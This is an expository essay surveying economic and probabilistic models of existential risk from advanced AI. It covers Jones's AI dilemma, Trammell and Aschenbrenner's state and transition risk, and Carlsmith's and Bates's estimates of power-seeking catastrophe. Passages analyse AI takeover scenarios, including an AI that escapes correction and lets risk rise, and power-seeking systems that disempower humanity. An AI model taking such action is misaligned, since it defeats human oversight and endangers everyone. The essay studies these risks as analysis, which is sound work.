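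The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality means more people as well as longer lives. Halving mortality lowers the rate at which the planner discounts the future from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. For that gain alone, the planner would accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing the future. Consumption gains push the cut-offs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 just above 25 percent.

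Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones reduces the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, with infinite consumption and γ = 2. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, the cut-off for acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the planner has more to lose. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30 to 91 percent. The discount rate including mortality is then 0.05 percent, compared with 0.55 percent without AI, so AI makes the future about eleven times as valuable.

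A planner of this kind considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse, and that a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk. This difference matters most for the mortality result, in which the planner gives individual deaths and deaths from extinction equal weight.

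### What others have changed

In the simple model, growth stops completely when the AI does. Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and spreads the risk and the growth over time. Spreading them out does not by itself alter the stopping rule. The growth after shutdown does. If g₀ is the growth rate without AI, the rule under log utility becomes

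value of a year of life = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ.

With Jones's 10 percent growth and 1 percent hazard, and a discount rate of 5 percent, the threshold falls from 10 to 7.6 and the planner runs the AI for 16 years instead of 40. Houlden sets γ slightly above 1 and finds that the time falls from 37 years to 15. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 6, so the planner never runs the AI. A patient planner has more to lose, because people would have become rich anyway.

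Houlden also lets society pause first to work on safety. In his calculation, with 30 percent growth under AI, a six-month pause lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if utility curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9 percent. When the planner could choose the length of the pause, it chose not to pause in many of Houlden's first results. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made the program settle on local optima, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in more cases.

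The mortality result depends on how much a planner values additional people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) lets AI directly raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, reasoning that if AI can double lifespans, it can presumably change birth rates too. This raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent in the original model to 52 percent, and faster population growth raises it further. As harsimony observes, a society that used such a cut-off at every dangerous turning point would eventually destroy itself. For example, it would have a 34 percent chance of surviving three gambles at 30 percent risk each.

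Harsimony therefore gives each addition to the population less weight than the one before. A logarithmic weight lowers the acceptable risk to 36 percent, and a more sharply curved weight lowers it to 8 percent. The 36 percent figure is doubtful because harsimony counts today's population as 1, whose logarithm is zero. Extinction also scores zero, so the planner initially values today's population no more than extinction. The 8 percent figure is calculated from the actual population and hardly changes with population growth.

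Growiec and Prettner assume that the AI is permanent. Their planner uses a discount rate of 3 percent and compares 30 percent growth with AI to 1.75 percent without it, under several kinds of danger. In one case, everyone dies on a known date. In another, the risk occurs only once, at the start, as in Jones's richer model. In a third, the hazard rate rises with consumption towards a ceiling, but it is nearly constant because it starts at about nine tenths of that ceiling.

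| Most danger the planner accepts | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date of certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| One-off risk | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Ceiling of the yearly hazard | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

(Their text gives the one-off risk for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, but their table has 0.0028 as a probability, which is 0.28 percent.)

Growiec and Prettner regard γ = 1.5 as realistic and conclude that a planner should tolerate almost no risk. Jones accepts far more, with a one-off risk of 4.9 percent even at γ = 2. Most of the gap comes from how they value life. Jones fits his utility function to the observed value of a year of life, which is six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at the consumption people need to survive, and their results correspond to a starting level about 47,000 times as high. With γ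 = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Replacing only that value with Jones's six raises the acceptable one-off risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their near-zero tolerance therefore depends at least as much on where they set zero wellbeing as on the curvature they emphasise.

### What a constant rate hides

In these models, people don't learn about the danger from experience. In Jones's example, a society that has run AI safely for 39 years still believes the hazard is 1 percent a year, because the model treats that number as known. In reality, 39 safe years would be some evidence that the hazard was lower.

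Waiting doesn't make the AI any safer either, except in Houlden's version. A planner with a constant h has no reason to postpone a technology worth using, since it will be just as dangerous in ten years. Jones lists safety investment and delay among the things he leaves out, and he suggests that calculations like his apply once the risk can't be lowered any further. (He dealt with spending on safety in his 2025 paper.)

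The 40-year result also assumes that the AI's capability has no effect on the danger. The hazard is still 1 percent a year at the end, when AI has made the economy 55 times larger. The stopping rule still works if the hazard changes on a known path, because the planner only has to compare the value of a year of life with g divided by the current hazard. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.5 percent a year and doubles every ten years as the AI becomes more capable. With log utility and 10 percent growth, the planner stops after about 14 years and accepts a total risk of about 11 percent. If the hazard stayed at 0.5 percent, the same planner would run the AI for 140 years.

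## How does risk grow with the scale and speed of technology?

Several economic models derive the hazard rate from the size of the economy, the level of technology, the speed at which technology advances, and what people give up for safety. This helps explain why the danger grows and whether people could change its course, whereas assuming that the hazard rate doubles every ten years only specifies the timing. The causes in these models follow known paths, so the hazard path is deterministic. The catastrophe is the only random event, and in some of the models it may never happen.

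### Consumption, safety goods and the scale effect

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone, in 2020. His economy produces consumption goods and safety goods, and workers and researchers can move between the two sectors. The hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with safety goods:

h = h₀ × (consumption)ᵃ / (safety goods)ᵇ.

If the economy doubles and keeps the same mix of goods, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(a−b). Aschenbrenner calls this the scale effect. When a is larger than b, a bigger economy is more dangerous even if it devotes the same share of output to safety. For example, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, doubling both kinds of goods raises the hazard by 15 percent. To keep the hazard steady while consumption doubles, people would have to produce 2.3 times as many safety goods.

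If the scale effect is moderate, the hazard rises at first and later falls. Poor people gain a lot from extra consumption, so they devote few resources to safety. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and researchers into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows that faster growth can therefore be safer, because although it makes each year more dangerous, people spend fewer years in danger before they are rich enough to prioritize safety.

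This argument can fail if the scale effect is large and returns to research diminish quickly. Safety goods then have to grow much faster than consumption. That requires ever better safety technology, and each advance takes more research than the last. Aschenbrenner concludes that an eventual catastrophe may then be unavoidable.

Thorstad considers this model the best argument that humanity is living through a time of perils, but he rejects it. A *Summary* of his paper explains that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Philip Trammell then joined Aschenbrenner to rewrite the paper so that the hazard depends directly on technology. They believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism.

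### Why faster progress can be safer

The rewritten paper begins with a world in which nobody makes policy. One number, A, stands for the whole state of technology, including dangerous inventions such as engineered pathogens and protective ones such as vaccines. The hazard rate depends only on A, so all of the risk is state risk. Since A keeps rising and passes through each level once, the cumulative hazard can be added up in two ways:

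H = ∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ h(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

The first integral adds up the hazard over years, and the second over levels of technology. Ȧ is the speed of progress, or how much A rises per year, so 1/Ȧ is the number of years the world spends on each unit of technology. Doubling the speed halves the time at each level without changing the hazard there, so it halves H.

Suppose technology passes through a stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and then one with a hazard of 0.6 percent a year, after which the world is safe.

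| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Years at 0.1 percent | 30 | 15 |
| Years at 0.6 percent | 30 | 15 |
| Cumulative hazard, H | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the first 30 years | 3% | 10% |
| Chance that it ever happens | 19% | 10% |

The faster path more than triples the risk for people who live through the first 30 years, so they have good reason to find it reckless. The slower path becomes more dangerous only after about 42 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this reverses a common view, because concern for the near future can justify slowing technology down, while concern for the distant future favours speed.

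The argument requires a safe final stage, because without one H is infinite at either speed. In some cases, though, a permanent acceleration makes survival possible. Suppose the hazard at technology level A is 1 percent a year divided by A, and that A starts at 1. If A rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard falls too slowly to keep H finite. If A instead rises by 2 percent every year, H is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of surviving forever is 61 percent.

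A permanent halt, by contrast, freezes the hazard at its current level, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If such shocks recurred often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

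Some readers of the first version argued that if the hazard is low today and a high peak lies ahead, it may be better to stop than to climb over the peak. Over an unlimited future, stopping can't be the better choice if a safe stage really lies beyond the peak, but over shorter periods it can. A world that halted at the Stern Review's 0.1 percent a year would probably last another century, and a ten-year halt at that rate would add only 0.01 to H. Whether to stop therefore depends on how high the peak is and how confident people are about what comes after it.

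### Safety measures that take time

The argument for speed also assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does not, with a hazard rate proportional to A × x. Here x = 1/(1 + t)² represents policies and tools that improve with calendar time, whatever happens to technology.

Suppose h = 0.1 × A × x. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, H is 0.2 and the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent. If A instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate still declines every year, but too slowly to keep H finite, so the chance of surviving forever is zero.

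*Technology Speed Limits* includes a short extension in which a harmful technology can become harmless while people build institutions or develop technical fixes. Using the technology on a larger scale never raises the chance of this improvement in any period, and may lower it. Waiting then makes the technology safer, whereas in the simple state-risk model it only prolongs the exposure. Many real safeguards may work this way, since legislatures need time to pass laws and researchers need time to test new methods.

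People can also speed up some technologies and slow down others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk of pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of research. Their results concern only uniform acceleration, a narrower question than most AI policies raise.

### How a richer society might buy safety

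The first model gives no reason to expect a safe stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for one by adding a planner who responds to the danger. Technology A now also measures the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. The planner lets people consume a share x of this maximum and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but risky product or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption and the hazard rate are

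C = A·x and h = h₀ · A^α · x^β.

The exponent α is above zero, so new technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same. The exponent β is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce the hazard more than later ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α, so people can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x falls by half. The hazard is then multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. If β were no larger than α, people could make the world ever safer only by letting consumption shrink to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

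Like the limits on the scale effect in Aschenbrenner's first version, this assumption excludes the worlds in which catastrophe is unavoidable. The new model answers Thorstad's complaint that risk comes from technology and not from consumption. But it gives no evidence that people can offset dangerous technology by giving up consumption, and Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils could apply to that claim instead.

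The planner at first sacrifices nothing. Extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth relatively little, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises at the rate αg. Once people are rich enough, the planner begins to give up consumption and from then on keeps the following two quantities equal:

C^(1−γ) = β × h × v.

The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption. The right side is the expected loss from the extra hazard this increase brings, where v is the value of the future if humanity is still alive. Rearranging gives h = C^(1−γ)/(βv), so the long-run hazard depends on the utility curvature γ.

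| γ | C^(1−γ) as consumption grows | Value of the future, v | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows | Grows at the same rate | Settles at a constant | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Grows in proportion to time | Falls like 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Shrinks | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

In the middle case, the hazard falls towards zero, but the sum of 1/t over all future time is infinite, so H is too. Survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because people's desire for more consumption then fades quickly enough for them to put safety first.

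If γ is below 1, growth can shorten humanity's expected future. With γ = 0.5 and the other values from the paper's simulation, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, and at that rate the expected time to catastrophe is 200 years. If technology stayed at the simulation's starting level, the hazard would be about 0.024 percent a year and the expected time to catastrophe about 4,200 years.

When γ is above 1, the hazard rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country develops and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

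### What the simulation shows

The simulation in the 2024 version starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent, and γ is 1.5. The present is year 75, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose the remaining values so that the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, the figure from the Stern Review. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, at slightly under 0.2 percent a year. The chance that people never cause an existential catastrophe from today onward is about 65 percent.

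That chance corresponds to H = 0.43, of which only about 0.03 comes before the peak, so more than nine tenths of the danger comes during the long decline. In the long run, the hazard falls by just 0.4 percent a year, and halving it takes more than 170 years. Even this requires the planner to reduce x by 1.2 percent a year, although consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year. The 65 percent chance therefore depends on society giving up a growing share of its potential consumption for centuries.

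Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let technology leap ahead by ten years, which multiplies A by about 1.22. The world skips ten years in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent a year, so H falls by about 0.011. The chance of survival rises by roughly 0.7 percentage points. This small gain depends on the leap itself being safe. If the leap carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe, it would do more harm than good.

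Faster growth can have a second benefit in this model. If people expect to be richer, they value the future more, so they may accept stricter safety policy before the growth arrives. A proportional increase in the level of technology affects policy about as much as an equal proportional cut in the planner's discount rate. Economic growth can therefore have some of the same effect as persuading people to care more about later generations.

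Technology also has to keep growing fast enough. If it grew only as a power of time, tᵏ, long-run survival would be possible with the simulation's values only if k were above 5. An economy that added the same amount of technology every year (k = 1) would be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually.

### What if nobody chooses the best policy?

The planner is the most doubtful part of this argument. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about an early draft, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the level of consumption isn't the main issue, because countries of any wealth may spend on war and develop dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. He thought that if countries could settle their conflicts and understood the risks well, they could clearly have high consumption and very low existential risk. Another commenter agreed and warned readers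 not to change their beliefs much based on such a simple model.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept much of this. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the current response to existential risk is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future at a conventional rate. They also acknowledge that bad policy can weaken or reverse the link between growth and safety. But they reply that policy need not be right today, as long as it eventually balances the value of consumption against the value of safety. Slowing technology would then lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of becoming rich sooner.

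Suppose the failure is complete and the planner in the simulation never gives up any consumption. The hazard then keeps rising by 2 percent a year from its present 0.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe passes one half after 135 years. With growth of 4 percent a year, it passes one half after 84 years. Catastrophe is eventually certain at either pace, but it comes much sooner with faster growth. Shulman's objection is therefore serious, because competition between countries could last as long as the danger does.

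Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their results are no argument against regulating risky technology. In their model, growth lowers risk partly because it brings severe regulation sooner. Some readers have nonetheless taken the paper as a general case against caution. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, concludes that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure".

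### When the danger comes from the advance itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then turn to transition risk, as when a laboratory creates an unfamiliar virus or a company trains an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. They let the hazard depend on the speed of progress:

h = h₀ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard depends on speed. With ζ = 0, speed has no direct effect on the hazard and the formula describes pure state risk. If policy stays fixed, the cumulative hazard H over a range of technology levels is the sum of h₀ · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) across those levels, so doubling the speed multiplies H by 2^(ζ−1). The table shows this effect for a stretch of progress that has H = 0.2, or an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, at normal speed.

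| ζ | H at double speed | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 33% |

When ζ = 1, the chance that a discovery causes disaster doesn't depend on how many others are made at the same time. Making the same discoveries sooner therefore brings the risk forward without changing the total, as in Jones's model of the AI dilemma. Gan notes that slowing the same advance in this case leaves the transition risk unchanged but prolongs exposure to state risk.

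For transition risk with ζ = 1, faster growth makes the hazard curve taller as well as narrower, with roughly the same area underneath, exactly as one reader of the first version expected. For state risk, faster growth narrows the curve without making it taller, because the height depends only on the level of technology.

If ζ is above 1, running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. That might happen if researchers need the results of one experiment to recognise the dangers of the next. Slower progress then lowers the total risk, even if it reaches the same level of technology.

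Whenever ζ is above zero, a complete halt removes all transition risk, because people never reach the more advanced levels. A slower advance still passes through every level eventually, so a policy that delays an AI system without preventing it can leave the system's transition risk unchanged.

Adding a planner makes acceleration look safer again. Once the planner starts giving up consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. Before then, the limit is still 1. The planner in the simulation gives up no consumption for about another 25 years, so the higher limit would not justify speeding up today.

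The higher limit also depends on how safety measures work. In the formula, one sacrifice of consumption protects against every experiment under way at the time. To halve the danger of each of two equally risky experiments, people have to give up consumption in two periods if the experiments take place one after the other, but in only one period if they take place together.

Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is a shared protection because it covers every laboratory at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In AI, a general method for detecting dangerous behaviour might resemble the monitoring, while tests that developers must repeat for every new model would resemble the equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the benefit of shared protection, and they don't regard the model as a thorough study of transition risk.

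### The safest speed when both risks exist

In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put more weight on the combination of the two risks. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people richer and safer. According to a passage that 2PM reproduces from the new version, the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

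A simple case shows what determines the safest speed. Let s be the speed of progress, with s = 1 at today's pace. State risk adds a constant amount m to the yearly hazard, and transition risk adds n × s². A fixed distance takes time in proportion to 1/s, so the total hazard is proportional to

(m + n·s²)/s = m/s + n·s,

which is lowest when s = √(m/n).

If transition risk at today's pace is a quarter of the state risk, the safest speed is twice today's. If it is four times the state risk, the safest speed is half of today's, and if it is a hundred times the state risk, the safest speed is a tenth of today's. The safest speed can therefore be positive but still far below today's. If superintelligent AI is mostly a transition risk, and rushing makes it much more dangerous, then going slowly is safer under this model.

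### An AI that lets the danger grow

Growiec and Prettner describe a future in which the choice of policy has passed out of human hands. In one of their five scenarios for an AI takeover, the AI lets the hazard rate rise as the economy grows, and nobody can correct it. The hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at the rate g, then

h(t) = ε × ln C(t) = εgt, S(t) = e^(−εgt²/2), expected survival time = √(π/(2εg)).

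The yearly hazard rises by ε each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. With ε = 0.001, humanity's expected survival time is about 280 years at 2 percent annual growth, but only about 72 years at 30 percent. The path of the hazard is known here too, and only the date of extinction is random.

The hazard in this scenario is a state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, so a faster economy spends less time at each level of consumption. Faster growth seems to have opposite effects in the two models when we compare the chance of reaching a given level of consumption with the expected date of extinction.

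| With ε = 0.001 | 2% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival time | 280 years | 72 years |
| Time until consumption is 1,000 times higher | 345 years | 23 years |
| Chance of surviving until then | 30% | 92% |

Faster growth makes people more likely to become a thousand times richer, as the change of variable from time to technology level implies. They still die sooner on average, because the hazard keeps rising and no safe stage follows. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the future becomes safe because a planner reduces x, which nobody can do after this kind of takeover.

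Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that rises with consumption but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Extinction is still certain, but the pace of growth matters less as the hazard nears the ceiling. They have no data to choose between this formula and the logarithmic one. Under both, an early period of low hazard does not guarantee long-run safety, because the AI's goal prevents the later turn towards safety that the Kuznets curve requires.

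## What changes when the size of the risk is unknown?

The models so far assume that the yearly hazard of advanced AI and its growth rate are known, although nobody has measured either. A probability distribution can describe an unknown number like these. Replacing that distribution with its average works for some models but gives badly wrong results for others.

### Two possible hazard rates

Suppose the yearly hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, for an average of 1 percent. The true rate is fixed but unknown, and the date of the catastrophe is random under either rate.

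| Years | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 1.9% | Average of the two | Survival at a known 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 82.7% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 15% | 53% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.007% | 30% | 0.7% |

When the hazard is unknown, averaging the hazard and averaging the survival probabilities give almost the same chance of survival over ten years. Over 500 years, averaging the survival probabilities gives a chance 45 times higher.

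Uncertainty about the hazard rate h raises the average chance of survival because the survival curve, e^(−ht), flattens as h increases. If the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, the lower rate adds 54 percentage points to the chance of surviving a century, compared with a known rate of 1 percent, and the higher rate removes only 22. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. The difference is small over short periods because the curve is nearly straight there. The expected wait for the catastrophe also rises, from 100 years at a known 1 percent to 526 years, the average of 1,000 and 53.

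Surviving also changes what people should believe about the hazard. Most worlds with the higher hazard end within the first century, so someone who began by thinking the two hazards equally likely and is still alive after 100 years should be about 86 percent confident that the hazard is 0.1 percent. The average hazard among surviving worlds falls from 1 percent to 0.36 percent over that century, and after 500 years it is almost exactly 0.1 percent. The average falls because the more dangerous worlds are more likely to have ended, even though the hazard within each world stays the same.

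For a planner today, an unknown constant hazard is therefore equivalent to a known hazard that starts at 1 percent and declines towards 0.1 percent. A hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, so this planner gives the distant future much more weight than one who is sure the hazard is 1 percent. The reply to Thorstad used the same effect when it mixed the Stern Review's extinction risk with Ng's lower one.

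None of this applies to a one-off risk. If an AI kills everyone with probability p on the day people switch it on, the chance of survival is 1 − p. This is linear in p, so the average p gives the correct average chance of survival.

### Catastrophe as a branching path

Many estimates of AI risk divide the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, without using a hazard rate. Growiec and Prettner use a tree of such steps to calculate the probability of doom as p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that good goals later go wrong and resist correction.

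Growiec and Prettner give values for the four numbers in nine scenarios. The table shows two of these scenarios and the probabilities of the other endings, calculated from the same numbers.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | No such AI | AI, but no takeover | Takeover that goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
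| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 11% |

Growiec and Prettner chose these values to come close to overall guesses by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 percent) and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10 to 25 percent). Neither man supplied the separate numbers, which Growiec and Prettner call numerical illustrations. The two rows have almost the same probability of doom but describe very different futures. In the "Radically Agnostic" scenario, there is a 50 percent chance that the economy carries on much as before. In the other scenario, the AI certainly arrives and people most likely keep control of it.

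The tree leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, so its total covers only part of the risk from AI. It also doesn't specify a time period, and its four numbers can't be interpreted without one.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

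| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
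| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40 percent for the fifth step is an example of the judgement involved. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control. But people who had let AI systems do that much damage would already have failed to heed many warnings, and Carlsmith thought they might fail again.

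He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. With pessimistic and optimistic values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, even for this one kind of catastrophe, because AI could disempower people even if some of the steps don't happen. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

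In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Of his six original numbers, the 65 percent for the first step is probably the most outdated. Growiec and Prettner (2026) cite forecasts that AI able to do all economically valuable work will arrive between 2027 and 2047. If the first step were certain and the other five numbers stayed the same, the product would be about 8 percent.

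A known weakness of such chains is that people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the product. Carlsmith checked for this in his own estimate with a three-step version and again reached about 5 percent (65% × 35% × 20%), though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

The estimate also depends on whether the chain lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This framing may bias readers towards low estimates. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar concern, that it may be more natural to think of many separate routes to disaster. Someone who gives 80 percent to each of six steps would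 put the probability of catastrophe at 26 percent if catastrophe requires all six to go wrong, but at 74 percent if survival requires all six to go right.

### Replacing the numbers with distributions

Carlsmith's product uses one number for each step, and he was unsure of all six. Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to carry that uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws a value for each unknown from its distribution, runs the model and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the records show both the average result and how widely the results vary. Jones used this method in his 2025 paper on safety spending. With 5,000 draws, the simulated frequency of an outcome that should occur half the time will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of 50%. More draws reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct any errors in the distributions themselves.

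Bates applied the method to Carlsmith's chain in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, for arguments against its own views on AI. Bates asked 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. The questions assumed that the AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated an AI that escapes control from one that somebody deliberately uses to destroy humanity. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation then picked one answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together.

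When Bates multiplied the average answers for each step, the risk was 18.7 percent. In the simulated combinations, the risk was below 3 percent in about half and 50 percent or more in about one in twenty. The main estimate of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting every simulated probability into odds, multiplying them all, and taking the 5,000th root. The plain average of the simulated probabilities was 9.7 percent.

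A shorter chain shows why the results cluster at the low end. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and half of the people asked give each step a probability of 10 percent while the other half give it 90 percent.

| Answers drawn | Chance of this draw | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three high | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two high, one low | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One high, two low | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Three low | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

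One low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 1. So half of the draws give a risk below 1 percent. But the average over all the draws is 12.5 percent, the same as using 50 percent for every step. As long as the computer draws the steps independently, uncertainty spreads out the results without changing their average.

The same must hold for Bates's simulation, so uncertainty can't explain the fall from 18.7 to 9.7 percent. The figure seems to have fallen because Bates had averaged the answers for each step by their odds, and plain averages would have been lower.

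### The average or a typical value?

Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that "means are misleading" for a question like this. Several readers replied that 1.6 percent could not be the overall probability of catastrophe. Bates's own results support their objection, because a 5 percent chance that the risk is 50 percent or more contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability by itself.

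For a choice that people have to make now, without learning any more, the plain average of the possible probabilities is the right guide to the chance of winning or losing. Suppose a gamble pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The average chance is 25 percent, so the gamble is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9 percent, at which the gamble would lose $11 on average, so someone who relied on that figure would turn down a good bet.

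Most of the essay's argument concerns what to do with the whole distribution, and Bates did not insist on the 1.6 percent. In a discussion of the essay, Bates compared the problem to buying a house with a 10 percent chance of fire each year, for which the owner would buy expensive insurance. But if the risk is 50 percent for houses in the area wired by one bad electrician and 1 percent for the rest, the owner should first find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Bates advised funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. The most informative step in the simulation was whether people could contain an AI already trying to take power.

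This advice holds if people can find, in time, the facts that separate the safe worlds from the dangerous ones. It may also matter what determines which kind of world we are in. A 50 percent chance that the risk is nearly zero and a 50 percent chance that it is nearly total could have more than one explanation. The difficulty of the technical problem could determine the outcome, in which case safety work would change little. The outcome could also depend on which companies build the AI, and governments can influence that.

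### Steps that rise and fall together

Bates's simulation could combine one person's optimism about building a safe AI with another's pessimism about stopping a dangerous one, but a person's beliefs about the two tend to be related. Someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align may also expect them to be hard to contain, perhaps because they believe AI will become extremely capable. Bates acknowledged that the method fails if the steps are strongly correlated, and Carlsmith had already noted that his own sampling experiments missed some correlations.

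Correlation between the uncertain numbers can have a large effect on the average probability of doom. If the four numbers in Growiec and Prettner's tree each average 0.5 and are independent, that probability is 19 percent, however uncertain each number is. If instead all four are 0.9 or all four are 0.1, with equal odds, each still averages 0.5, but the probability of doom is 80 percent in the bad case and 0.2 percent in the good one, which averages to 40 percent.

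In Bates's survey, multiplying each person's own answers together gave an average risk of about 17 percent, against 9.7 percent when the computer mixed answers from different people. Some people skipped questions, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Bates found only modest correlations between most of the steps and thought the broad pattern would hold despite them. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, largely because this removed a few very low answers.

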